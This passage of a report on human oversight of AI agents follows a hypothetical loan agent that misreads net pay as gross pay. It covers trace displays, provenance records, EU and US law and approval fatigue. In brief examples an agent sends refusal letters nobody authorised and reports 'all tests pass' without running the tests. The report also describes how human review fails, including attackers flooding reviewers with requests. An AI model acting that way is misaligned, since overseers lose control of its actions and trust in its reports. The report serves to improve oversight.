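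The researchers suspect that green ticks in the final study's new interface contributed to the higher confidence. The interface put a tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to the trace. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand and deliberately followed the trace even when it was wrong, as an automated version might. A tick could therefore repeat the agent's false claim but look like an independent check.

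Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. It was even harder to tell what the agent had never looked at. One participant said it was possible to check certain facts but not whether the search had been complete.

### Too much detail or too little

A full trace is tiring to read, but a summary can hide the agent's mistakes. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to rank the full trace and the three shorter displays, participants put the full trace last for overall preference but first for how well it would support checking, apparently because they knew they needed the detail but didn't want to read it.

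The right amount also depends on the reader. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. They asked what transparency meant in such a system and got very different answers:

- Some wanted to debug the system. One wanted to know at every moment what information an agent was using, because that was where things could go wrong.
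- Others wanted users to know the system's limits, including what it can't do, so that they would not rely on it too much.
- Those concerned with audits wanted a log of what each agent had fetched, which tool it had picked and why.
- Several wanted to show how the agents worked together, for example as a group chat or a diagram.

Naik and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict. A developer's log may overwhelm an ordinary user, and a summary written for that user may leave out what an auditor needs. All 13 interviewees had built such systems, so their answers show what builders think users need. The bank's customers might have asked for something else, such as a person they could call.

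Timing causes another conflict. One interviewee called it a "catch-22" that transparency matters for long-term trust, but early customers don't ask for it because they first want to see that the system works. Another said that developers start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because the system may not have kept the logs needed to investigate.

A system can keep a full log without showing all of it to everyone. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted an overview from which they could open the details. To choose which details to make prominent, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking each claim about an outcome to the call that verified it, and marking claims that no call verified. If an agent reported "all tests pass" without running the tests, the developer would then see at once that the claim was unverified.

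This would point the developer to a specific gap instead of asking them to judge whether the whole process looks sensible. But it would catch only claims without evidence, so it would still miss the loan agent's misreading of the payslip.

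## What it takes to make the input data visible

The bank's rule was sound, but the loan agent refused a qualified applicant because it had treated her monthly pay after tax, €2,600, as her pay before tax. A loan officer might also have missed the mistake, but the applicant would have noticed it immediately because she knows she earns €3,500 before tax.

The person a decision is about is often the only one who can spot a wrong record. An officer can catch a date of birth in the future or a salary that differs between two documents, but can't tell from an applicant's credit file that a missed payment was someone else's. As with the COMPAS forms, even a low error rate per entry can leave many files with a mistake. Most of these mistakes won't change the decision, but nobody can tell which ones do without seeing the entries.

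### Explanations with and without the inputs

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations still affect reliance when people can see only some of the inputs. In the study, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanations. The others got SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each input instead of a single value. For example, a loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with any income between £42,000 and £48,000.

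After 40 houses, participants chose for each of 30 more whether they or the AI should estimate the price. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. For half of the 30 houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features, such as living area or year of construction.

When participants could see every feature, those who had received interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than those who had received no explanations. SHAP scores and ordinary counterfactuals made no significant difference. When three features were hidden, none of the explanation groups differed significantly from the group without explanations, and every group chose the AI more than half the time.

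One interpretation is that people need to see the inputs to use what an explanation has taught them. Knowing how the AI treats living area is little help if they can't see it. But participants may also have assumed that the AI still had the information they lacked, so it was reasonable to let it decide. Their own estimates were generally less accurate than the AI's anyway. A loan officer who can't see the applicant's records may defer to the model for the same reason, regardless of the explanation.

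The experiment didn't test whether people would catch a wrong record, because the researchers never gave the AI one. They also compared the groups separately for complete and incomplete information. A significant effect in one comparison but not the other is weak evidence that hiding the features changed the effect. The abstract calls interval counterfactuals superior to the other explanations, but they were significantly better only than no explanation.

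### Who looks at the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight factual claims each, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and how certain the AI was. Two documents that the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. Participants could accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest got neither.

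All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. They accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they accepted its verdicts.

Explanations did affect how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Reading less could save an officer time if the explanation summarised the documents accurately, but it could also keep him from finding a document that contradicts it.

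People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), while people who trusted it more said they used the explanation more (0.26). Both correlations are weak, and because participants rated their trust at the end, it is unclear whether trust affected what they used or the reverse. One participant wrote "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but another said that seeing the AI contradict the evidence made it less trustworthy.

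The paper also appears to contain a reporting error. It gives a correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI, but negative correlations between the same two measures in each of the three groups. These can't both be right if the groups trusted the AI about equally, as the researchers report. The three negative figures average −0.29, so they probably describe the use of evidence instead. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study as a chapter, so it adds no independent support for these results.

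Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. It does show that people will read evidence that is close at hand when their task is to judge the answer. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources.

The researchers had deliberately removed the names of the sources, and participants complained. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language, or treated statistics as a sign of credibility. A loan officer who sees "monthly income: €2,600" without a source is in a similar position, since an exact figure can look reliable wherever it came from.

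### Citations that few people open

Citations can make an answer seem reliable even to people who don't read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted its answers, from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, while others saw ones the researchers had picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

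People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. They gave those answers lower ratings. When the citations they had checked were random, the average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

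The relevant citations could help someone check an answer, but they did not show where it had come from. The chatbot wrote the answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for pages that matched it. A bank's agent could likewise attach a payslip to a decision it had made without reading the payslip.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults. Participants saw AI-generated search results on nine subjects, including vaccines and inflation. Adding reference links increased their trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The links had the same effect whether they were valid, broken or invented. The effect was larger for people without a college degree.

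The two experiments had different results on whether bad citations raise trust as much as good ones. This may be because a random link to a page about another subject is obviously wrong to anyone who looks, while an invented reference can look plausible. In both experiments, people trusted an answer more because it had citations, without checking whether the citations supported it.

If a bank's screen lists "credit file, payslip, lending policy" under every recommendation, loan officers may well trust the recommendations more, but this wouldn't show that they had checked anything. A better test of the screen would be to plant mistakes in some of the records and count how many the officers find.

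### What a provenance record contains

To check an input, a reader needs to know where it came from and what happened to it on the way to the decision. A provenance record holds this information for each piece of data. For the applicant's income, it might look like this, with invented dates and version numbers:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the applicant's income |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | The document or database, and the exact place in it | The applicant's August 2026 payslip, line labelled "net pay" |
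| **Time** | The date of the data and the time the agent fetched it | Paid on 28 August; fetched on 14 September at 10:02 |
| **Version** | The edition of the source and of the tool that read it | First upload; document reader 4.1 |
| **Transformation** | Every change between the source and the decision | €2,600 × 12 = €31,200; €31,200 × 0.85 = £26,520 |
| **Step that used it** | Where the value affected what the agent did | Step 5: compared with the £30,000 threshold |
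| **Sought but not found** | Searches that returned nothing | None |

The source field reveals the mistake, because the lending rule refers to income before tax and "net pay" is pay after tax. But the document reader in the loan case returned only "monthly income: €2,600", so the agent couldn't have recorded which line of the payslip the figure came from. The bank would need a reader that also returns the figure's position on the page. Until then, it could enter "line unknown" in the record and show an image of the payslip next to the figure.

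The other inputs need entries too:

| Input | Source | Time or version | Step that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | Credit agency's file | File as of 1 September | None after step 1 |
| £0.85 to the euro | Bank's currency service | Rate on 14 September | Step 3 |
| Minimum income of £30,000 before tax | Bank's lending policy | Version in force since 1 July | Step 5 |

The record shows that the agent fetched the credit file but did not base the refusal on it, which a list of opened documents would not reveal. An investigator can also use the dates and versions to identify what to restore before rerunning the decision.

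The last field in the first table is the hardest to fill in. "None" is accurate, because the agent didn't search for anything that it failed to find. But it also didn't open the application form, which gave a salary of €42,000 a year, or look for an annual statement. A log records only what the agent did, so the bank needs other information to find these gaps. Comparing the documents in the applicant's folder with the ones the agent opened would show that it hadn't opened the form. To find out that an annual statement was missing, the bank would have to decide in advance what evidence a refusal requires, such as two sources for income. Lin and colleagues specified the necessary facts in advance for their simulated cases.

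The applicant doesn't need to see all of this. A useful version for her would be: "We used an annual income of £26,520 before tax. We calculated it from the 'net pay' line of your August payslip. Is this correct?" She could answer the question without understanding anything about the agent.

### Turning a log into a graph

Most agents leave a chronological log, which makes it hard to trace where each step's data came from. Neighbouring entries may be unrelated, and a figure from step 2 may not reappear until step 40. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns such logs into graphs. Some nodes represent tool calls, and others represent data, such as files and returned values. Links connect each call to the data it used and produced.

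The program builds the graph in stages:

1. It lists each tool call with its arguments and its result.
2. It extracts anything in a result that could identify a piece of data, such as a file name, web address or storage number.
3. If a later call's arguments contain the same identifier, it links the data to that call.
4. It looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as the same value appearing in an earlier result and a later argument, and stores these as possible links.
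5. A language model reviews the draft and proposes changes. The program rejects any change that refers to something that doesn't exist or makes a call depend on a later result.

The graph marks exact links, possible links and the language model's changes differently, so a reader can tell which connections are certain. This matters because the program reconstructs the links afterwards, when some of the evidence may be missing. Suppose the loan agent used a calculator to multiply 2,600 by 12. The number 2,600 also appears in the payslip reader's result, so the program could record a possible link. But if the agent did the multiplication itself and sent only €31,200 to the currency converter, the payslip reader's result and the converter's input would have no number in common. The graph might then have a gap between the payslip and the converted income, and a reader would need to look there.

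Software that records dependencies while the agent works could avoid some of these gaps, but only if the bank can modify the agent's harness. Reconstruction, by contrast, works on logs the bank already has. Wu and colleagues can also combine several runs into one graph, which might show that the loan agent usually opens the annual statement and that this run took a different path.

It is not yet clear how accurate the graphs are. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand across ten logs and call the early results promising, but they have not published a full evaluation. Their two demonstrations, on a physics problem and on gene data, show what the graphs can reveal but do not measure how often the graphs are right.

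### What tracing systems still lack

A graph of this kind shows which data influenced a decision, but not whether the data justified it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these questions in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They call the whole graph of a run "execution provenance" and the part that shows what supports or contradicts each claim "evidence tracing". In the loan case, the €2,600 on the payslip caused the refusal, but it doesn't support the claim that the applicant earns less than £30,000 before tax. If the graph simply linked the figure to the claim with an arrow, it could make a bad inference look well documented.

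Wang and colleagues found three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as both finding errors and enforcing safety rules. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from the original data to the final answer, so developers have no standard way to measure whether a system traces it correctly. Few works report traces that would reveal tampering.

The log's lack of protection against tampering would matter in a dispute because the bank holds the only copy. A common safeguard is to store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. If an outside party also keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, the bank can't recalculate all the fingerprints without being detected. This protects the log from later changes, but it doesn't correct data that was wrong when recorded,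 such as a misread payslip.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed relevant systems. They started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, and no second independent reviewer checked their selection or ratings.

### A right to reasons and data in Europe

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants a right to see the personal data a lender holds about them. When a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

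The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

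The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds reasonable, such as one about a household budget that the scoring model never used.

Under the ruling, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank therefore couldn't satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by sending an applicant its agent's full log. The CJEU suggested that in a case like this one it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

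In the loan agent's case, a counterfactual about income would not reveal that the agent had the applicant's income wrong. The general right of access can expose this error. The CJEU pointed out that this right must let people check that their data is correct, and that it extends to the credit profile a firm creates about them. An applicant could therefore ask for the income figure the bank used as well as the reason for the refusal, and have the figure corrected.

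The right to reasons depends on how far the decision is automated. The law firm Arthur Cox's commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, following an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer really weighs the case, Article 15(1)(h) may not apply, although the applicant can still ask for her data.

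### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles affect what people can find out about a decision:

| Article | Who gets the information | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | Mainly the developer, the lender and regulators | The system must be able to log events automatically |
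| **13** | The lender that uses the system | The developer must make the system clear enough for the lender to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| **86** | The decision subject | The lender must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 doesn't require a full provenance record. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, it lists items the log must contain, including the input data that produced a match. It has no such list for credit systems. A log entry such as "payslip read at 10:02" might show what the agent did, but it wouldn't show which line of the payslip the agent used. Article 86 covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, so it could help an applicant whose case falls outside Article 15(1)(h).

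The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 13. The new date is fixed, so it won't move again just because technical standards are late.

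The delay does not directly affect Article 86, which is in another chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A rejected loan applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could therefore expect the lender to argue that the right has no practical effect yet.

According to Legal 500, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its loan agent in November 2027 could avoid the logging duty until it made such a change. But agents change often, and a regulator might have to decide whether replacing the underlying language model counts as significant.

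### Refusal letters in the United States

Under US law, lenders must give refused applicants reasons but can disclose less about the data behind them. A lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite insufficient income without mentioning the figure it used.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate federal law, helps applicants see one source of data, the credit report. If a lender refuses credit because of information in a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The copy would help her find a stranger's missed payment on her file.

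The applicant supplied the payslip herself, and it is correct. The wrong income figure exists only in the agent's calculation, so she could check both her credit report and her payslip without finding it. A letter with one line stating the income figure the agent used would solve the problem.

### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

An applicant may need other people's data to check a decision. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert thought that the customer should get the formula, the value assigned to each of her factors, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over 12 months. She could have used the list to check whether the firm had treated her like everyone else, but it would also have contained other people's data.

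The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal other people's data or its own trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling also prevents countries from denying access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. This is a reasonable compromise for the formula, since an independent body can check the firm's claims without making the formula public. But the process is slow, and few people would see it through over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm owed the customer an explanation, or at least better grounds for withholding one. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

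Provenance records create a privacy problem. If the bank copies every document its agent opens, it creates a second store of payslips and bank statements, some of which will mention partners or employers. It could instead store only a reference to each document and a fingerprint of it. A thief would then learn less from the record, but nobody could check the decision once the original document was gone.

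Lenders also worry that applicants will use what they learn to game the system. This is a better reason to withhold some information than to withhold all of it. An applicant who knew in advance that the agent reads only the latest payslip could apply just after a bonus. Telling her afterwards that the bank used £26,520 gives her much less to exploit, and she would still need evidence to correct it. The bank should fix its reliance on a single payslip anyway, because one month's pay is a poor guide to annual income.

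### Too much data to read

An agent that opens hundreds of records could produce a provenance table so long that nobody reads it. A sensible way to shorten it is to start with the inputs that could plausibly be wrong by enough to change the decision.

In the loan case, the applicant would have qualified if the agent had recorded monthly pay of at least €2,942, which is 13% more than it did. An exchange rate of £0.97 to the euro instead of £0.85 would also have changed the result, but a currency service is unlikely to be wrong by that much. A payslip figure can easily be wrong by more than 13% if the reader confuses pay before and after tax, which differ by 35% for this applicant. The income figure should therefore go at the top of her letter, with its source, and the exchange rate can go further down.

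This ranking requires someone to judge which errors are plausible. It also covers only the data the agent used, so the €42,000 on the application form would not appear in it. The letter would need a separate line for documents that the agent had but did not open.

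## Where people can step in, and what they need there

A letter that states the income figure lets the applicant spot the loan agent's mistake, but by then the bank has refused her. Someone at the bank could have stepped in sooner. An oversight point is a moment when a person can inspect, approve, correct or stop a system. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversee coding agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it while it works and review the output afterwards. Together with approving single actions and hearing appeals, these make six oversight points in the loan case.

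| Oversight point | What the person must see | What they can still change | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting the task and permissions** | Which records the agent can open and what it can do without asking | Everything | The permissions are broader than the job |
| **Reviewing the plan** | The steps, and the documents and figures the agent will use | The method, before the agent has acted | The plan looks sensible but leaves out the detail that matters |
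| **Approving a single action** | The exact action, the evidence for it and whether the bank can undo it | That action | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| **Taking over during the run** | Whether the agent is running, waiting or finished, and what it has done so far | The remaining steps, and any earlier ones the bank can undo | Nobody notices the problem in time |
| **Reviewing the result** | The result next to its sources | Anything that hasn't left the bank | The mistake leaves no visible sign |
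| **Hearing an appeal** | The applicant's evidence and the data the bank used | The decision, but not the delay | The applicant never appeals, or the bank repeats its first check |

People know most about a mistake at the end of the process, when they can do least about it. Before a lending agent starts work, the head of lending can prohibit any action she chooses, but she doesn't yet know that the agent will misread a payslip. The person who hears the appeal can learn about the error from the applicant, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

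### Setting the task and permissions

Suppose the head of lending tells the agent to "process today's applications". She expects a recommendation on each one, but the agent takes the instruction to include sending refusal letters. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites work on delegation that treats an agent's authority as limited and revocable, so a broad request doesn't count as permission for every action that might follow from it. The bank could let the agent read credit files and draft letters but give it no means of sending them, a limit that holds even when nobody is watching.

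But it only covers problems someone has foreseen. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use a spreadsheet agent. Three had trouble turning their goals into concrete instructions, so they left the agent to make assumptions that might not match what they wanted. The head of lending might likewise not think to specify that "income" means income before tax.

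Permissions also tend to grow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so rules that looked narrow removed most of the protection.

### Reviewing the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an agent's plan, its actions or both. The study divided 248 online participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and the fourth had to accept whatever the agent did. Everyone did the same six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.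 The agent's initial plans were flawed for the first three tasks and flawless for the other three.

Editing the plan helped with the currency task. The request involved two transactions, but the agent had put both into one step, and the software could turn each step into only one action. The task always failed without edits, but 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded when participants could edit the plan.

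Participants who could edit the agent's plans made all three flawless plans worse on average. In the alarm task, where the agent carried out the plan by itself, success fell from 95% to 75%. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. When an agent plans better, more of its plans are already good, so editing has fewer flaws to fix and more chances to do harm.

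He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated in about 50% of cases, whether or not participants could edit. Someone who trusted all six initial plans would also have scored 50%, and participants came close to trusting them all. Their trust was calibrated in at least 75% of cases for the flawless plans but in at most 27% for the flawed ones.

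That measure is a little strict, because it counted the plan for the credit card task as flawed even though the plan led to the right outcome 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. Trusting that plan was reasonable. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones people considered riskiest, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate.

Plans looked more helpful in a different experiment. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the user. The choice of strategy affected how many problems people encountered more reliably than whether they fixed them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's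 ability to correct a problematic action as much once it was visible.

The two experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Letting people rule out actions in a plan may work well even if letting them rewrite its steps does not. For example, the loan officer could strike out "send the letter" without changing the rest of the plan.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. People evidently engage more with plans, although many rejections may come from users who have changed their minds about what they want. Closer attention to the plan would not have helped the loan applicant, because the agent's method was sound. The officer could have caught the mistake when reviewing the plan only if it had specified which line of the payslip the agent would use.

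### Approving single actions

In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants who supervised the execution saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Supervision clearly helped in only one task, the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. With automatic planning, supervision raised that task's success rate from 6% to only 23%.

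Across all six tasks, 54% of attempts succeeded when the agent did everything and 53% when people supervised only the execution. The group involved in both stages did best, at 56%, but the difference was not significant. Supervision also didn't calibrate people's trust in the outcome. Of the 124 participants who could change an action, 114 did so at least once. But they were carrying out requests from a dataset, and might have noticed more if the trip had been their own.

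Automation bias and approval fatigue make approvals unreliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for evidence against it, and it can affect even the first decision of the day. Approval fatigue develops with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as what happens when people have approved many requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

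Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the actions were safe. To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

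The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers missed 83% of the early ones. Automation bias may be part of the reason. Testers may also have failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Developers might do better when their own database is at risk.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting this check as a replacement for manual approval and did not report in its article what share of safe commands the check also blocked. Adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

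A check for dangerous commands would not have helped the loan applicant, because sending a refusal letter is a routine action. The officer needs to see "Refuse: annual income £26,520, from the 'net pay' line" before he approves the letter and while he is still reading the requests.

### Taking over during the run

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents that operate a screen and interviewed eight practitioners about them. They list several ways for users to intervene while an agent works: pausing it, taking control, demonstrating an action and going back to an earlier step. They add that users first need a clear signal of whether the agent is running, has finished or is waiting for an answer.

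This signal matters most to people who aren't watching. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. A loan officer who does the same might return after an hour to find the agent has been waiting for a missing payslip since the first minute. Or he might assume it is waiting for him when it has already sent the letter.

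As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving steps to interrupting. Blockchain News reports that, in a study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they do so particularly during complex tasks or when something looks unusual.

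This could mean that experienced users have learned where to look. But an agent that doesn't stop for approval does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt, and experienced users may also give it harder work. The figures don't show how many problems either group missed.

Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended on the controls people had and on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. For example, a stop button is of little use to an officer who sees "reading payslip… converting currency… done" scroll past.

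Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses when it is about to change data or formulas, or to make a choice that affects later steps. It groups the minor operations in between. At each pause, the user sees the formula and the cells it draws on, and can question or correct the step. Several of the eight people in the first study had been afraid to correct anything because they couldn't predict what else would change. PISTA therefore keeps the original version and creates a second one with the correction, so that users can compare them.

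In an evaluation, 16 people used both PISTA and an equally capable agent without these features. With PISTA, they found errors that a final review would have missed, and they felt the result was partly their own. The sample is small, and feeling ownership is also a risk, since people may defend a result they helped make. The equivalent for the loan agent would be to pause after step 3 and show where the £26,520 came from.

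### Reviewing the result

A review at the end is convenient because the officer can do it when he has time, and it works well for visible mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a "silent" defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they did.

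The people who missed the defect did carry out a review, but some made only general checks, some never ran a test that could have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. The payslip error is also a silent defect. An officer could confirm that €31,200 converts to £26,520, that this is below £30,000 and that the letter has the right address, and every check would pass. The useful check is to compare the income with the application form.

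People's experience is an unreliable guide to how many such errors they miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a given type of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it plausible. One would expect this difference even if most failures went unnoticed, because people can't report failures they didn't notice.

The bank can also make a final review more useful by delaying the consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions people can reverse, such as saving a draft, doing a trial run or moving a file to a recycle bin. If the agent holds its letters until the afternoon, an officer who finds the mistake at noon can still prevent the refusal.

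### Hearing an appeal

An appeal brings in the applicant, who knows what she earns. If the letter states the income figure the bank used, she can send her annual statement and the bank can correct its record. Whoever hears the appeal needs this evidence, the data the agent used and the authority to reverse the refusal. A reviewer who only reads the agent's summary will probably reach the same answer.

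Appeals also correct only the errors that hurt the applicant. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses has a reason to complain, but one who gets a loan because the agent overstated her income does not. And many people with good grounds never appeal. In the Dublin court experiment, an explanation made people less inclined to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are right.

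### When a check is worth its cost

The officer's calculation of whether checking saves him time also works for the bank, which has to add the cost of stopping cases that were fine. A check pays for itself when:

*error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of review + cost of false stops*

All of these are averages per case. Suppose 2% of an agent's decisions are wrong, a reviewer corrects half of the errors, and each uncorrected error costs the bank €5,000. The review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × €5,000 = €50 per case. Suppose also that a review takes 15 minutes at €40 an hour, which is €10, and that the reviewer wrongly holds up 5% of the sound cases at a cost of €100 each, which adds 0.98 × 0.05 × €100 = €4.90. The review costs €14.90 and prevents a €50 loss, so it is clearly worth it.

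If the officer catches only 5% of the errors, the check prevents a loss of €5 but still costs €14.90. With these figures, the bank breaks even if he catches about 15% of the errors, which is slightly more than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

By this calculation, an action the bank can undo for €20 rarely needs approval, but an irreversible one may need it even if errors are rare. A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors are left. If an automatic check had already removed 89% of the errors, the officer's review would prevent a loss of only €5.50 per case, even if the officer caught half of the remaining errors.

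Checks also draw on a reviewer's limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people too many requests can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day with the risk described above and 180 minor ones, of which 0.1% are wrong at a cost of €100 each. An officer who reviews only the 20 and catches half of the errors prevents an average loss of €1,000 a day. If the officer has to approve all 200 and catches only 5% of the errors, that figure falls to about €101. Even an approval that takes two seconds can cause the officer to miss errors elsewhere. The paper also warns that attackers could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with requests.

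The rule counts only the bank's losses unless someone decides to include the applicant's. A wrongful refusal might cost the bank €300 in profit and the applicant far more. If the bank leaves out her loss, it will review too few refusals.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

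- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems, such as banks, must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus postponed both articles, so they will apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027.

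Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant still has the right to get a person to intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision.

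Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about people who supervise a system while it runs, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives people affected by a decision a way to reach a person afterwards. Like the right to reasons, the right in Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer really decides. European data protection authorities have said in their guidance that token involvement isn't enough, and that the officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank whose officer approves 200 refusals a day would have a weak argument that its decisions aren't automated.

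Neither article specifies what share of errors a reviewer has to catch. A bank could provide a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and its officers might still catch only 5% of errors.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

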